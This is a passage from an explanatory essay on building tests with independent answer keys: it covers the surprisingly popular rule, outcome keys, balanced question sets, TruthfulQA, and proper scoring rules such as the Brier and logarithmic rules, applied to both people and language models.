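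The rule did worse than a majority vote among the football students and better in the other rows, though mostly by a small margin. In the elections, all the workers together got 88 of 110 races right with the rule and 87 with a majority vote. The rule did worse when it was limited to people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, getting 71.8% of the races right, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote of the same people.

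The surprisingly popular rule may also be a poor way to combine answers from language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how models would expect each other to answer from how often their answers occurred together. It proves that, under its assumptions, a majority vote separates the right answer from the others at least as well on average as the surprisingly popular rule. The rule subtracts the support each answer was expected to get. If models are usually right, the right answer is expected to get more support than the others, so the subtraction reduces its lead.

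Ai and colleagues suggest that models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. That may not always be true, since the research described earlier on more than 350 models found that they often make the same mistakes.

A language model could also score well against a surprisingly popular key without knowing anything about Pennsylvania. If it could accurately predict both how people vote and how they expect others to vote, it could work out which answer is surprisingly popular. Predicting both is harder than predicting the majority, because few people write down what percentage of others they expect to agree with them.

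### Waiting for the outcome

The football games and elections had independent answer keys because the results settled which predictions were right, so a popular mistake would still be marked wrong. If the events happen after a model's training ends, the model can't have learned the answers from its training text.

Typical answers can still score well against an outcome key, because majorities are often right. In the elections, someone who always gave the majority's prediction would have been right on 79.1% of the races, compared with 60.8% for the average person. But other respondents can do better than the majority, as FiveThirtyEight's forecasts did in all three studies. That would be impossible if the majority's answer were the key.

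For a script concordance test, a test maker could base the answer key on what doctors later learned about similar patients. Such outcomes are harder to find for questions about tact, because people may never discover how a different response would have worked. A single outcome also depends on luck. If a new finding makes a disease 70% likely, a doctor who calls it probable has judged well even if the patient turns out not to have it. A test therefore needs many cases, or a key based on the share of similar patients who had the disease.

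### Choosing questions that people get wrong

A test maker with an independent answer key can also choose questions so that typical answers have no advantage. For their general knowledge study, Prelec and colleagues tried out 150 true–false questions and chose 80 by pairing hard ones with easy ones. For example, they paired a question that 30% of people answered correctly with one that 70% answered correctly. Most people wrongly rejected the statement that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique, while 90% knew that the femur is the longest bone in the human body.

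In the trial, the majority was wrong on 39 of the chosen questions, right on 39, and tied on two. Someone who always gave the typical answer would get about half right, as would someone who always gave the unpopular answer or tossed a coin. The average person would also get about half, because each pair averages 50%, so the typical answer no longer beats the average person. Anyone who scores well above half must know something that can't be learned from the majority's answers.

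The balance may shift slightly with new test takers, since chance makes some questions look harder or easier in a trial than they are. It also requires a trustworthy key for the questions the majority gets wrong. In the psychology of emotions, a test maker could use findings that contradict popular belief, such as the research on bullies' self-esteem. A panel like the one for the MSCEIT 2 can credit such findings, but someone would have to choose enough questions on which the public is wrong. If experts disagree with the public without good evidence, the test maker has only replaced the public's consensus with the experts'.

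### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark whose questions invite false answers that people often repeat. Published sources support the correct answers. One question is about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and a common false answer is that they get arthritis. The paper calls such answers imitative falsehoods because a model trained to predict human text may learn to reproduce them.

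In 2021, the largest models tested on TruthfulQA were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models predict text more accurately, including text that repeats misconceptions, so the researchers thought making models bigger was unlikely to solve the problem.

The high human score suggests that a misconception can appear often in writing even though most test takers avoid it. TruthfulQA therefore penalises a model for repeating misconceptions it has read, but someone who gave the typical test taker's answer could still do well. A set of questions balanced like those of Prelec and colleagues would prevent this.

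Later models did much better, mainly because developers changed how they trained them. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the version trained only to predict text did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but that GPT-4 was far ahead after further training on human feedback. This fits the original prediction that size alone would not be enough. The finding about larger models therefore applies to text predictors of that period and doesn't show how truthful today's chatbots are.

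TruthfulQA is now less useful for comparing new models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have learned the corrections along with the misconceptions. A high score shows that a model no longer repeats these errors, but it is weak evidence about errors that nobody has listed. The *TruthfulQA* paper warned that a strong result would not show that a model is truthful in specialised fields. To test current models this way, researchers would need new, unpublished questions about misconceptions that are still common.

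### Scoring the whole spread of answers

When no independent key exists, a test maker can ask respondents how people's answers are divided instead of asking for one answer. For the photographed face, respondents might estimate the percentage of people who would choose each label. A respondent who knows only the most common answer then has to reveal how little they know about the others.

Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the test maker picks one viewer at random and gives credit equal to the probability the respondent stated for that viewer's answer. A respondent who states the true shares of 5%, 60%, 20% and 15% earns 0.425 on average, while one who claims to be certain of "sad" earns 0.60.

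A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because respondents get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. One example is the quadratic, or Brier, rule, which counts the viewer's answer as 1 and the other answers as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these numbers and the stated probabilities. A lower total is better.

If pⱼ is the true share of viewers who choose answer j, and qⱼ is the probability that the respondent states for it, the average penalty is

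1 − Σpⱼ² + Σ(qⱼ − pⱼ)².

The first part, 1 − Σpⱼ², depends only on how divided the viewers are. For the photographed face it is 1 − 0.425, or 0.575. The last part is zero only when the respondent states the true shares. A respondent who is certain of "sad" adds 0.05² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.15², or 0.225, which brings the average penalty to 0.80.

Another proper rule uses the negative logarithm of the probability stated for the viewer's answer, the same measure of error that developers use to train language models. The table compares the rules. The second row uses the probabilities of a model that has learned the true shares but answers at a temperature of 0.5.

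| Stated probability of happy, sad, scared, angry | Average credit, improper rule | Average quadratic penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 60%, 20%, 15% | 0.425 | 0.575 | 1.06 |
| 1%, 85%, 9%, 5% | 0.535 | 0.659 | 1.27 |
| 25% each | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.39 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.600 | 0.800 | Infinite |

Under both proper rules, certainty in the modal answer scores worse than giving all four labels the same probability. The logarithmic penalty is infinite because the respondent gave zero probability to answers that some viewers chose. Under the quadratic rule with four options, certainty scores worse than equal probabilities whenever fewer than 62.5% of people choose the modal answer. The quadratic rule barely penalizes certainty on a nearly unanimous question, so a test of this kind needs questions that divide people.

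Proper rules work for questions of fact too. Prelec and colleagues used a quadratic rule to award bonuses in one of their studies of state capitals. Respondents who claimed to be 60% sure gained 9 points for a right answer and lost 11 for a wrong one, while those who claimed to be certain gained 25 or lost 75. Someone who was right 60% of the time would therefore gain an average of 1 point per question by claiming 60%, but lose an average of 15 by claiming certainty.

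### How well do models predict disagreement?

Nguyen and colleagues compared models with people on common sense and also tested whether models could predict how widely people accept a statement. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees. For the best model, the resulting common-sense scores correlated at 0.43 with those from real people. The human scores had a reliability of 0.60, so even the best model fell well short of the correlation the data allowed.

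Some of the differences followed a pattern. Gemini Pro 1.0's imaginary population agreed mostly on figures of speech, while real people agreed more often on simple, literal statements. Part of the mismatch comes from having only about 23 raters per statement, so the measured share on a divided question can easily be wrong by 10 percentage points.

Correlation is also a poor measure of overconfidence. If people accept three statements at rates of 55%, 65% and 75%, a model that predicts 97%, 98% and 99% has a perfect correlation but would do badly under a proper scoring rule. Most of the models in this study gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they could look worse under such a rule. Asking models to state percentages may help, because the sampling research described earlier found that models can describe a spread of answers that they fail to reproduce when they choose answers themselves.

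Predicting how people's judgments will split doesn't settle which judgment to act on. Gordon and colleagues point out that a website must eventually remove a disputed comment or leave it up. Even if a model predicted the split exactly and got the best possible score, many users would disagree with either decision.

Correctly predicting how people will answer shows knowledge only of their answers. If 90% of viewers take a fake smile for a happy one, the best prediction is that 90% will call it happy, and a respondent can predict this without noticing that the smile is fake.

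A test maker who knows what the smiling person felt could ask respondents whether the smile is genuine and, separately, how other viewers will answer. The test maker would score the first answer against an independent key and the second against the other viewers' votes, using a proper scoring rule. Someone who recognises the fake smile and knows that most people won't can do well on both questions, while someone who knows only the typical answer can do well on the second but will get the first wrong.
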